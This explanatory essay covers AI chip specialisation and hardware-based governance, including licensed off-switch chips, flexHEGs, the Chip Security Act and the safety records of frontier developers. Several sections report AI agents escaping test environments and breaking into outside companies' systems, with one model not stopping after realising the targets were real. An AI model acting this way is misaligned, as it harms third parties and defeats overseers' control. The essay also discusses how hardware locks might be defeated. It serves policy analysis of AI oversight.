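Taalas released its first chip, HC1, in February 2026. It contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024 for anyone to use. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas co-founder Bajic claims that HC1 produces 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, nearly ten times as fast as the best competing system, while costing a twentieth as much to build and using a tenth of the power. About three weeks after the launch, AI Central found no published independent tests.

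Bajic admits that the model gives worse answers on HC1 than on GPUs, because Taalas stored the weights with very low precision. The chip's owner can adjust the model slightly with small sets of extra weights but can't replace it. Taalas has to make a new chip for each new model, which it says takes two months. *Ankhdjet* (2026), a paper on a similar open-source design, explains that only two of the masks change, so Taalas doesn't have to pay for a full new set each time.

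A chip that is many times faster may still take a long time to pay for itself, because break-even depends on how much money it saves. AI Central compares Taalas's claimed cost of 0.75 cents per million tokens with about two cents for similar open models on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, a saving of only 1.25 cents. At that rate, recovering the $30 million Taalas spent to bring out HC1 would take 2,400 trillion tokens, or around 4,500 HC1 chips running at full speed for a year. The true figure may be lower, since Taalas can reuse much of the work for later chips.

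Small models are already cheap to run, so the larger savings are in frontier models, but HC1 provides the least evidence about those. A frontier model would have to be spread over many chips that constantly exchange data. Taalas planned to put a frontier model on its second-generation chips in the winter of 2026, but AMD has not announced which products will use the technology or when.

Google is reportedly working on a less rigid design. The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* cites two unnamed people who say that a chip informally called Frozen v2 would build in part of Gemini's architecture, the structure of the model's calculations, but still let Google load new weights. Staff on the project expect it to produce six to ten times as many tokens per unit of power as Google's newest TPUs. Google has not confirmed the project, and its spokesperson told The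 Information that not every project goes into production.

According to Tom's Hardware, an earlier design of the chip, led by Google's chief AI scientist Jeff Dean, would have fixed the weights as well. Google dropped it because a chip tied to one version of Gemini would become obsolete too quickly. Frozen v2 could remain usable across several versions, as long as they share an architecture. Google hopes to deploy it as early as 2028, in smaller numbers than its TPUs, and has not decided how much of the model to fix.

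According to The Decoder, Google probably won't sell Frozen v2 to outsiders, because the chip would be useful only for Gemini, but could use it to undercut OpenAI and Anthropic on price. Google is well placed to do this because it owns the model, the chip design and the data centres. A chip maker that wanted to build an equivalent for Anthropic would need the company to reveal Claude's architecture and promise not to change it for years.

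### The hardware lottery

Chips also influence which ideas researchers pursue. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, named this effect in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea can fail for decades if no affordable machine runs it well.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had worked out most of the important methods by the end of the 1980s, but the computers of the time ran them slowly and the field fell out of favour. It took off around 2012, after researchers began training networks on GPUs, which were made for video games and suited neural networks only by luck. Hooker notes that Google used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and that a year later another team did a similar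 task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Hooker warns that specialised chips make it more expensive to try different approaches. In the invented example, running today's kind of model costs $1.00 per million tokens on general chips and $0.10 on the specialised one. Suppose somebody invents an architecture that needs only a fifth of the computation. Running it on general chips would cost $0.20, which is still twice as much as running the old design on its specialised chip. A company might design a chip for the new architecture, but only if it expects enough demand to cover F, and customers have little reason to switch before that chip exists.

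The opposite argument is that one architecture is now general enough to justify its own hardware. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Liu and colleagues argue that a single language model can do many tasks that used to need separate systems, so a chip that runs only that model is still useful for a wide range of work. They also think competition is moving from capability to efficiency, which would make hard-wired chips attractive. But frontier models have improved rapidly since they wrote, which is a reason to doubt that competition is shifting this way.

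### Would specialisation slow AI down or speed it up?

Hard-wired chips would not necessarily reduce catastrophic risk by slowing AI down, though they do give developers a reason to replace models less often. A developer that has spent $500 million on chips for its current model has a reason to keep using it until it has earned that money back. AI Central points out that businesses often keep a model for months or years once they have tested it, and some of OpenAI's users objected when it moved them to a newer one. But a developer can train a successor on GPUs while the old model earns money on cheaper chips. It can also use the new model internally, where some of the gravest risks arise, before it makes any new hardware.

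Fixing an architecture in silicon would do even less to slow AI progress. Frontier models have used the transformer since 2017 and still improved enormously through larger training runs and better training methods. Google could load each improved set of weights onto Frozen v2. The chip could delay a completely new kind of AI, but whether that helps depends on what that AI would be like. Safety researchers would have more time to study transformers, but it would also be harder for a safer architecture to compete.

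Cheaper inference is likely to speed up AI development. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on serving customers, and specialised chips cut that to $4 billion. It could spend the other $6 billion on training, or cut prices and attract more users. The GPUs that used to serve customers would also be available for training. Cheap inference could make training itself cheaper too, because much of modern training consists of having a model attempt problems many times and rewarding its successes. This works best with chips that accept new weights, because the model changes as it learns.

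Faster agents could also leave people much less time to notice an attack. The attack on Hugging Face took OpenAI's agents a weekend. Agents that think ten times as fast could do the same work in a few hours if nothing else held them up.

Specialisation seems more likely to speed AI up than to slow it down, because the lock-in mostly affects architecture, while developers can spend the savings on almost anything. The strongest reason for doubt is that the savings are unproven at the frontier, since HC1 runs a small model from 2024 and Frozen v2 may never go into production.

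Hard-wired weights would also make it more expensive to withdraw a model. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of chips with two years of useful life left when its safety committee discovers that the model helps people make weapons. If the chips are GPUs or TPUs, the developer can load a corrected model the same day. If the chips hard-wire only the architecture, it can load corrected weights. If they also hard-wire the weights and a small adjustment can't fix the problem, stopping the model means scrapping the chips, and the committee will have to defend a $1 billion loss as well as the lost sales.

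## Could chips keep dangerous decisions out of the hands of those who profit?

Shareholders can rewrite a company's charter and staff can threaten to leave, but neither can alter a chip once it has left the factory. Two kinds of chip could make use of this. A licensed chip stops working unless people outside the company keep renewing its permission. A hard-wired chip has an approved model built into it, which the owner can run but can't replace or retrain. No published proposal appears to use specialised chips (ASICs) expressly to separate control of AI from its revenue, so anyone who wants such a scheme has to combine separate proposals. Most of these aim to stop chip smuggling or support treaties between states, and companies make hard-wired chips to save money.

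### How a licensed chip works

Licensed chips rely on digital signatures. The key holder has a private key, a secret number that can sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't forge one. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a design with these steps:

1. The chip generates a long random number, called a nonce.
2. The chip's owner sends the nonce to the key holder.
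3. If the key holder approves, it signs the nonce and sends back the signature, which serves as the licence.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer wired into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the chip adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the chip stops doing an essential part of its work, such as addition, until it receives another licence.

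Each licence works only with the number, or nonce, that the key holder signed, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power.

If the key holder does nothing, the chip stops. Nobody has to send an "off" signal, which an owner could block by disconnecting the chip from the internet.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take them about 29 days. If each licence covers a week's work, the developer needs five in a row, and the key holder can halt the run by withholding any of them.

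### Two signatures out of three

A chip could require more than one signature on a licence. Petrie suggests this to protect against stolen keys and to let several independent bodies share control, but leaves open who they should be. For example, the manufacturer could wire in three public keys, belonging to the company, a purpose trust and a public regulator. The chip would then accept a licence only if two of the three had signed it.

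The company will presumably sign whenever it wants to train a model, but it also needs a signature from the trust or the regulator, neither of which earns anything from the run. Even if investors replaced every director, or made new funding conditional on training starting this month, they would still control only one signature. Anthropic's founders and staff can together overrule its trust, but winning a vote would not by itself give them the trust's private key. The trust and the regulator could also sign without the company, but that would only allow the chips to run, and the company would still decide whether to start them.

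How much protection this gives depends on how often the outsiders make mistakes. In the table, the company always signs. Each outsider wrongly approves 30% of dangerous runs and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Signatures required | Dangerous runs that go ahead | Safe runs that the rule blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The company's alone | 100% | 0% |
| Any two of the three | 51% | 1% |
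| All three | 9% | 19% |

The two-of-three rule stops only about half of the dangerous runs, because the company needs just one outsider's signature. But it lets work continue if one party loses its key or refuses everything. Requiring all three signatures stops far more dangerous runs, but any one party could then stop all training. If the trust and the regulator relied on the same test reports and always made the same mistakes, both rules would let 30% of dangerous runs through.

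Key holders also don't learn what the chips are doing by signing a licence. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's own staff misread the warning signs, and outside key holders would probably have renewed the licence. Petrie suggests that later versions could keep a tamper-resistant log of the work each chip has done. That would help, but someone would still have to read and understand it.

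### How far the designs have got

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working if its basic software was out of date or if the chip lacked a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. It is better for a regulator to issue the licences if the aim is to separate control from financial incentives, because a regulator doesn't sell chips.

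Much of this technology already exists. iPhones block unauthorised apps, Google checks remotely that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres, and some commercial hardware already needs a renewable licence. But manufacturers did not generally design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the features secure enough.

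Petrie's design would be harder to defeat but is less mature, and Petrie reports no prototype. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip instead of using one security module. Each block needs its own licence and does some essential part of the chip's work, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without breaking the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

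In both designs, the chip only counts operations, so it can't tell training from serving customers. Key holders who wanted to stop a training run might have to stop everything else on the same chips. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are meant to be more selective. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can inspect everything going in and out. These processors would exchange signed messages to add up the work of thousands of chips. They could then confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing anything else about the model.

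FlexHEGs could also enforce rules, such as by stopping a large training run that lacked a licence or one whose model had crossed a limit on a test of dangerous abilities. They could encrypt a finished model so that only approved machines could run it, which would give key holders a say over internal use and release as well as training. The power to set these rules could lie with anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. The processors might need an update every three months to keep working, and these updates could change the rules without new hardware.

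FlexHEGs are the furthest from use. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In mid-2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still described flexHEGs as "conceptual" and recommended working on simpler licences in parallel. It is unclear whether anyone has built a complete prototype since. Petrie and colleagues expect the physical security and the checking software to take several years, though early versions could reuse security features that chips and network cards already have.

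### Keys shared between rivals

Hardware rules, like a compulsory regulator, could bind a developer's competitors. If every large cluster of chips needed signatures from both the United States and China, for example, neither country's developers could race ahead alone. This would answer much of the competition objection, provided both governments kept to the agreement.

Petrie and colleagues use a simple game-theory model to examine when states would keep an agreement not to race. The agreement is stable if a state that broke it would have at most a 75% chance of winning the race, if racing carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and if winning is no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. A rough calculation shows where these thresholds come from. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and losing the race or causing a catastrophe is worth 0, then breaking the agreement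 at these thresholds is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is almost the same as keeping it.

A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 20% would keep the agreement, because it would value breaking it at 0.90. If it put the chance at 1%, it would value breaking the agreement at 1.11 and would race. Whether governments keep the agreement therefore depends on how dangerous they believe AI is. Petrie and colleagues think a comprehensive agreement is very unlikely unless the major powers come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons.

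### Chips that run one approved model

The second route is to give customers chips that can run an approved model but cannot train a new one or run a different model that lacks safeguards. Taalas's HC1, which has a small Llama model built into its circuits, shows that such chips are possible.

Hard-wired chips could separate control from revenue because developers earn money mainly by running finished models, while many of the most serious risks come from training new ones. A GPU can do both, so a developer that buys more GPUs to serve customers also gains training capacity. Under a split system, the developer could sell access to as many hard-wired chips as it liked without gaining training capacity, and would need the key holders' permission to train models on general chips.

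The scheme works only if someone limits the developer's general-purpose chips (GPUs). Suppose a developer has 100 GPUs and, like Anthropic, uses most of its computing for research, with 73 GPUs for research and 27 for customers. If it moves its customers to hard-wired chips and keeps all its GPUs, it has 100 for research, 37% more than before. Hard-wired chips could therefore speed up the training that the scheme is supposed to control, unless key holders license no more than 73 GPUs.

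The original developer can still train models and use them internally. Customers can use a hard-wired model for hacking if it is good at it, or collect its answers and use them to train another model on ordinary chips. An owner might also use HC1's add-on weights to weaken the model's safeguards, unless the chip accepted only signed weights. A chip like Google's planned Frozen v2, which accepts new weights, would restrict owners less.

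Hard-wired weights need no licence, so there is no key that someone could steal, or withhold to stop the model. If testers find a serious flaw after the chips have gone to customers in several countries, someone has to persuade them all to switch off machines they have paid for. A manufacturer could add a licence to the hard-wired chip, so that a flawed model would stop when its licence ran out. This would leave the owners with useless chips, so they would probably want a promise of compensation before buying any.

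Licences could also restrict ordinary chips to running particular models, which Petrie lists as future work. This looks better than hard-wiring for controlling a dangerous model, because the key holders could approve a corrected model and withdraw the old one on the same day, but hard-wired chips already exist.

| Decision | Licence that counts operations | FlexHEG | Hard-wired chips for customers |
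|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new model | Key holders can stop the chips | Key holders can stop or limit the run | No effect on the developer |
| Use a model internally | Key holders can stop the chips | Only approved models run | No effect on the developer |
| Release it to customers | Key holders can stop the chips | It runs only on approved machines | Customers get only the built-in model |
| Withdraw it | All work on the chips stops | That model stops | Owners must switch off their chips |

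### Old chips and long delays

A rule for new chips does not affect those already in data centres, but total computing power is growing so fast that old chips soon provide only a small share of it. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of all Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, chips without one would provide at most an eighth of the total after 30 months.

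That eighth would still equal all the computing power that existed when the rule began. Developers could keep training models as large as today's, or somewhat larger ones if their methods improved. The locks would therefore mainly limit the largest future training runs. This would be useful if the danger grows with scale, but it would do little about models that are already dangerous.

Some existing chips could get a lock, though it would be easier to defeat than circuits inside the chip. CNAS suggests starting with an update to the firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, and Petrie had earlier proposed a firmware licence as the fastest way to get an off-switch. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers hardware that engineers could add to existing machines.

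Delay may be a more serious problem. New chips take years to design and manufacture, and replacing the old ones takes more time after that. If Paul Christiano is right about the danger over the next three years, a project that took four could come too late. The reply is that the work is still worth starting, because nobody knows when the danger will be greatest and the early stages have other uses. Petrie and colleagues point out that better chip security would also help developers protect their models from theft.

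Chip makers also have little reason to add a lock on their own, since buyers would usually prefer a chip that nobody else can switch off. CNAS suggests that the American government promise firms access to export markets in return for security features. Only a few allied countries make the most advanced chips and the equipment to produce them, so few governments would have to agree. But any state that can make AI chips could leave the scheme by producing chips without locks.

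Licensed chips therefore need the support of a government, and a government that can require locks can also order a data centre to shut down. Petrie describes direct physical control of data centres as the most straightforward method. For a developer in the United States, a lock would mainly change the default, because the developer would need approval to continue a run. Without a lock, a regulator that wants to stop a run may have to find evidence and go to court while the run continues.

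### Determined owners and ordinary users

An owner with enough money, skill and time may be able to defeat a lock on a chip it possesses. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Resisting a state that openly attacks the chips is a more ambitious goal, particularly if that state helped design or make them.

A frontier developer has more money than the secret project but much less secrecy. It would have to unlock tens of thousands of chips in buildings that inspectors could visit, without any of its engineers reporting it. CNAS thinks that chips that show permanent signs of tampering might be secure enough where occasional inspections are possible. So locks could work against an American developer some years before they were strong enough for use against a hostile state. But claims about a lock's strength are only estimates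 until somebody builds it and pays experts to attack it.

Data-centre chips have many uses besides frontier AI, such as weather forecasting and drug research. A lock that also halted those uses would do a lot of harm for little benefit. CNAS would apply the mechanisms mainly to data-centre chips and leave most consumer chips alone. Petrie and colleagues also discuss limiting small users only by the size of their clusters, and guaranteeing some kinds of work permanent permission.

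No chip can determine what people will do with its results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, which looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Licences are better suited to controlling decisions that depend on the size of a training run, or on which model is running, than to preventing misuse by customers.

### Abuse by whoever holds the keys

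Whoever holds a key that can stop a dangerous training run can also use it against a political opponent's business. A government might refuse to renew the licence of a company that had criticised it, or demand favours in return for renewal. Banks and hospitals abroad that ran on licensed American chips would depend on the US government's goodwill. Petrie and colleagues admit that a global system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse".

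They would reduce the danger by requiring several major states to approve every rule and by publishing the designs, so that anyone could look for hidden functions. They add that flexHEGs could be limited to verifying what chips are doing, with no ability to stop them, which would give states no new power of coercion. A trust or regulator would then learn of a suspicious run from the hardware but would have to stop it by other means. That could still be a real improvement, given how little OpenAI's safety committee may have known about the events of June and July 2026.

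Sharing the keys protects against abuse by one party. Under the two-of-three rule, a hostile regulator couldn't stop the company as long as the trust kept signing. But a regulator with good evidence of danger also couldn't stop a run that the trust had wrongly approved. Any choice of threshold involves this trade-off. In Bostrom's scheme, requiring more countries to agree before the data centres are halted makes a malicious shutdown less likely but a justified one harder to arrange.

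Giving each kind of work its own licence would do more to limit the damage. Licences for serving customers could last for months, and those for large training runs a week. Key holders could stop a training run without cutting off customers such as hospitals, and would have less power to threaten the company's income. Until chips can distinguish the two kinds of work, the developer would need to run them on separate clusters, and inspectors would need to check that it did.

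If the key holders lost every copy of their keys, the chips would stop permanently, and a thief who copied enough keys could license anything. Petrie recommends backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and licences long enough to outlast a broken network connection. Each licence renewal sends about 10 kilobytes of data out of the chip, which may worry owners who keep their data centres off the internet for security.

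Key holders may also be too willing to sign, for instance because they fear a rival, and the chip would enforce whatever they decided.

### What American law would require

The Chip Security Act, the American bill closest to this subject, deals with smuggling. It would require exporters of advanced AI chips to adopt security mechanisms, which could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*).

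On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that he was the last lawmaker who needed to agree. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. As of 4 December it was not yet law, and the final text was not public.

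An earlier version suggests the Act would do little to control developers. Huizenga (2026) filed that version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, in June as a proposed addition to the defence bill. It would let the Commerce Department choose among inspections, written confirmations from a trusted company, and signals that show roughly where a chip is. It explicitly does not direct the department to require a kill switch, demand physical changes to chips for location checks, or apply the rules to chips inside the United States. The final version may differ, although Eastland's sources described the changes to the bill as minimal.

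The Act's requirements would also take effect slowly. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, reports that the committee's version extends the original deadline for the first security requirements from 180 days to one year, and that stronger ones might not apply until about four years after the Act passes. Rehman also objects that the Act allows but doesn't require the government to record where each exported chip is and who uses it. Such records could help to verify a later treaty.

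The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

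Nvidia has since partly proved the point. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets Nvidia verify chips' identities and locations for government inspections, and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

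The Act could still make licences easier to introduce later, because CNAS's staged plan also begins with exported chips and firmware, and a location check needs some of the same secure software as licences would. But if the final text keeps the June exemption for chips inside the United States, the Act will not require a developer that trains its models there to get anyone's signature.

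## Have developers with separated control behaved more safely?

No frontier developer is known to have trained a model on chips that need an outsider's licence, so the evidence on separated control comes from ownership structures. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have separated control, have better safety ratings than Google DeepMind (owned by Alphabet), Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX), whose controllers profit from the business. However, models at four of these five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have broken into other companies' systems. The ratings also can't show whether separated control made OpenAI and Anthropic more careful or careful founders chose it.

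### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind is a useful comparison because its founders wanted structural separation and didn't get it. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 and paid for its large losses. The founders first hoped that an ethics and safety board would limit what Google could do with their technology. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis, describes another co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, as the DeepMind leader keenest to press Google into accepting such a board.

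The board started badly. Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman were among the guests at one of its meetings, held at SpaceX, and both later backed OpenAI. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis was angry that the two men had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard. Outsiders may have a stake in a company's competitors even if they have none in the company itself.

DeepMind's managers then spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. Their suggestions included a partial spin-out, which would have left Google with only part of the company, and a legal structure of the kind that nonprofit groups use (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). According to a news report on Techyes, the founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google called off the talks in late April 2021. DeepMind's work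 would instead go before an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives, who had a financial interest in Google's success.

DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power because they had sold their control rights in 2014 and could get them back only if Google agreed. Google had reason to refuse, since it would probably have had to keep funding a laboratory it could no longer direct. OpenAI and Anthropic limited their investors' power before they raised most of their money, when investors could only accept the terms or not invest.

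It is hard to say whether independence would have made DeepMind more cautious. OpenAI's nonprofit board was in full control when the company released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to *Book review*, OpenAI hurried the release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said in 2024 that the board learned of the release from Twitter.

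Mallaby concludes that ChatGPT's popularity destroyed the incentive to release AI gradually. About five months after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime", and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. So OpenAI, which had separated control, started this round of the race, and DeepMind followed without it. An independent DeepMind would have faced the same competitor and would probably have had less money.

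### Founders who can ignore their investors

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds shares with ten votes each, while the public's shares have one. If a founder owns a fraction s of all the shares, and everyone else's shares carry one vote, the founder's part of the vote is

10s / (1 + 9s)

Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta, which would give him about 60% of the votes. A founder in this position could sell shares until they owned only 9.1% of the company and still have half the votes.

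Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of its votes through a similar arrangement, but neither is its chief executive. Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Musk controls SpaceX, and xAI has been called SpaceXAI since he merged the two companies.

Founder control protects a company from impatient investors. Meta's virtual reality division lost more than $10 billion in every year from 2021 to 2025, and shareholders who objected could not stop the spending. Zuckerberg could spend as much on a six-month safety delay. Meta and Alphabet can also fund AI from their advertising profits, so they depend less than OpenAI and Anthropic on investors who might attach conditions to new money. They also have enough assets to pay for the damage from a very large accident, which gives them more reason than a smaller developer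 to wait.

But a founder's financial incentive is no better than other shareholders'. Suppose releasing a model early would earn the company $100 million but carry an expected loss of $10 million. A founder with 13% of the shares would gain $13 million and expect to lose $1.3 million, so he would favour release, as other shareholders would, unless he cares about something besides money. Founder control also leaves the decision to one person, whom nobody can replace if he misjudges the danger or changes his mind.

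Musk shows how hard it is to predict what such a person will do. He has warned about AI for many years, and a second copy of the *Book review* describes his strong reaction when Page called it speciesist to worry about AI replacing humanity. He set up xAI as a public benefit corporation in 2023, but it had dropped that status by 2024. Reviewers for a 2026 safety rating found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

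Zuckerberg, by contrast, said in September that Meta had delayed launching one of its Muse models for safety and security reasons, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The length and cost of the delay are unclear, so, like the delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested, it doesn't show what would happen if a great deal of money were at stake.

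### How the safety ratings work

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no real safety team at xAI. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, publishes the index twice a year with the stated aim of putting reputational pressure on companies that competition might otherwise push towards profit.

For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing. They drew on public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the domains they knew about, and each decided how to weight the indicators. A company's score in a domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of the six domains. An A+ is worth 4.3 and an F 0.

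The table sets the five developers side by side. "None known" may only mean that a company has not disclosed a pause.

| Developer | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can stop a release | Published safety framework (index grade) | Overall rating | Documented pauses or delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board, if the trust has filled its four of the seven seats | Managers and the board; the power of the board's safety committee is unclear | Yes (B−) | C+ (2.66) | Paused riskier training for several weeks in 2026 |
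| OpenAI | The company's board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints | Managers, or the Safety and Security Committee | Yes (C+) | C (2.28) | Two delays at the committee's request; several pauses in 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Executives; no independent body known | Yes (C) | C (2.01) | None known in 2026 |
| Meta | The board, whose members Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg and his managers | Yes (C−) | D+ (1.32) | Delayed a Muse model |
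| xAI | In practice, nobody without Musk's agreement | Musk and his managers | Yes (D) | F (0.65) | None known in 2026 |

All five companies have published a safety framework, so having one does little to set a company apart, but the content varies more. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI that links dangerous test results to the decision to release a model. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. They also want OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling its Safety Advisory Group, which advises them on whether safeguards are adequate.

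The rating is partly circular evidence for structural separation, because one of its indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. A rough check is to leave out the whole governance domain and average the letter grades in the other five. Anthropic then scores about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1, Google DeepMind 2.0, Meta 1.0 and xAI 0.5. The order is the same, but OpenAI is barely ahead of Google DeepMind.

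The index also rewards openness. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. Answering its survey is one of the indicators. For the first time, xAI didn't answer the survey, and it fell from fourth place to seventh, although the reviewers had many other criticisms of it.

The grades also don't measure how safely a model behaves once customers are using it, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't cover the break-ins that developers disclosed over the following months.

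### The break-ins at Google and Meta

In May 2026 Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a hacking test. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for several developers, had invented a company as the target. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) explains that its name matched a real internet domain and some of the test environments were connected to the internet by mistake. In one run, Gemini guessed passwords until it got in. In two others, it used login details it found in public code repositories. Google says the model stopped when it worked out that the systems belonged to real companies.

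A Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, exploited a security flaw in an outside company's service during another test by Irregular, according to Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* cites a report that the model also altered the company's internal environment. Irregular blamed the same setup error that had let Anthropic's models reach three organisations. OpenAI had a similar case, separate from its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

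Models therefore got into outsiders' systems at two developers with separated control and two without it. No such case at xAI is publicly known, but the index's reviewers found "gaping holes" in its evaluations, so xAI may have had fewer chances to discover one.

These cases are weak evidence about ownership because they have a common cause. Irregular's mistake would have connected a model to the internet no matter who elected the developer's directors. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence about a developer's own precautions, since agents at OpenAI, a developer with separated control, exploited an unknown flaw to get out of an environment that was supposed to be closed.

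The four companies differed more in how they informed the public. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all of them about the problem in late July. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and published its findings on 30 July, and OpenAI disclosed its case on 4 August (Hamit, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, 2026). Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August, the day The Information reported it. Google confirmed its incident only in mid-September, when the Wall Street Journal broke the story. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had thought disclosure unnecessary because the hacked companies suffered no harm.

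This fits the idea that separated control makes a company more open, but OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had made it public, and took months to reveal that in May its agents had also hacked RubyGems, a service for sharing software. The models' behaviour isn't evidence for separated control either. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's Claude, unlike Gemini, did not stop once it realised it was inside real companies.

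### Did the structures make the difference?

If structure had no effect on the ratings and every ranking of the five developers were equally likely, the two with separated control would still take the top two places one time in ten. The ranking would therefore be only weak evidence that structure affects the ratings, even if the structures had been assigned at random.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety and later created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They would probably have spent heavily on safety under any ownership structure, so Anthropic's good safety rating may reflect its founders more than its trustees.

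DeepMind's history supports this explanation. Its founders also worried about safety but failed to win independence from Google, yet Google DeepMind now scores almost as well as OpenAI and far better than Meta or xAI. If structure were the main influence, Google DeepMind's score should be closer to Meta's. Musk's record at xAI suggests that a founder's early concern about safety is not enough either, though any single company is weak evidence.

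Structure also made little visible difference to companies' promises about pausing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments. Some of the new versions depend on what competitors do, as the competition objection predicts.

Differences in disclosure distort the comparison further. A company that investigates its own tests and publishes the results will appear to have more accidents than one that does neither, and may appear to pause more often. The two delays that OpenAI's committee requested became public because its chair had to testify in a lawsuit. Google may have delayed models for similar reasons without telling anyone.

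Even a much longer record might not settle the question, because catastrophes are rare and near misses may not have the same causes. Suppose separation halves a developer's annual chance of causing a catastrophe, from 2% to 1%. The developer would then have about a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten years, compared with 82% if control were not separated. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that a developer's structure was working.

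### Publishing who can stop a system

The decisions themselves would be more informative. It would help to know when somebody wanted to halt a model, who had the power to do it, and whether the decision changed. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that developers publish this information. They want every developer to answer three questions:

1. Which people inside the organisation have the power to stop a system, and who is accountable if it goes ahead?
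2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the developer do if AI starts producing new AI too quickly for people to review?

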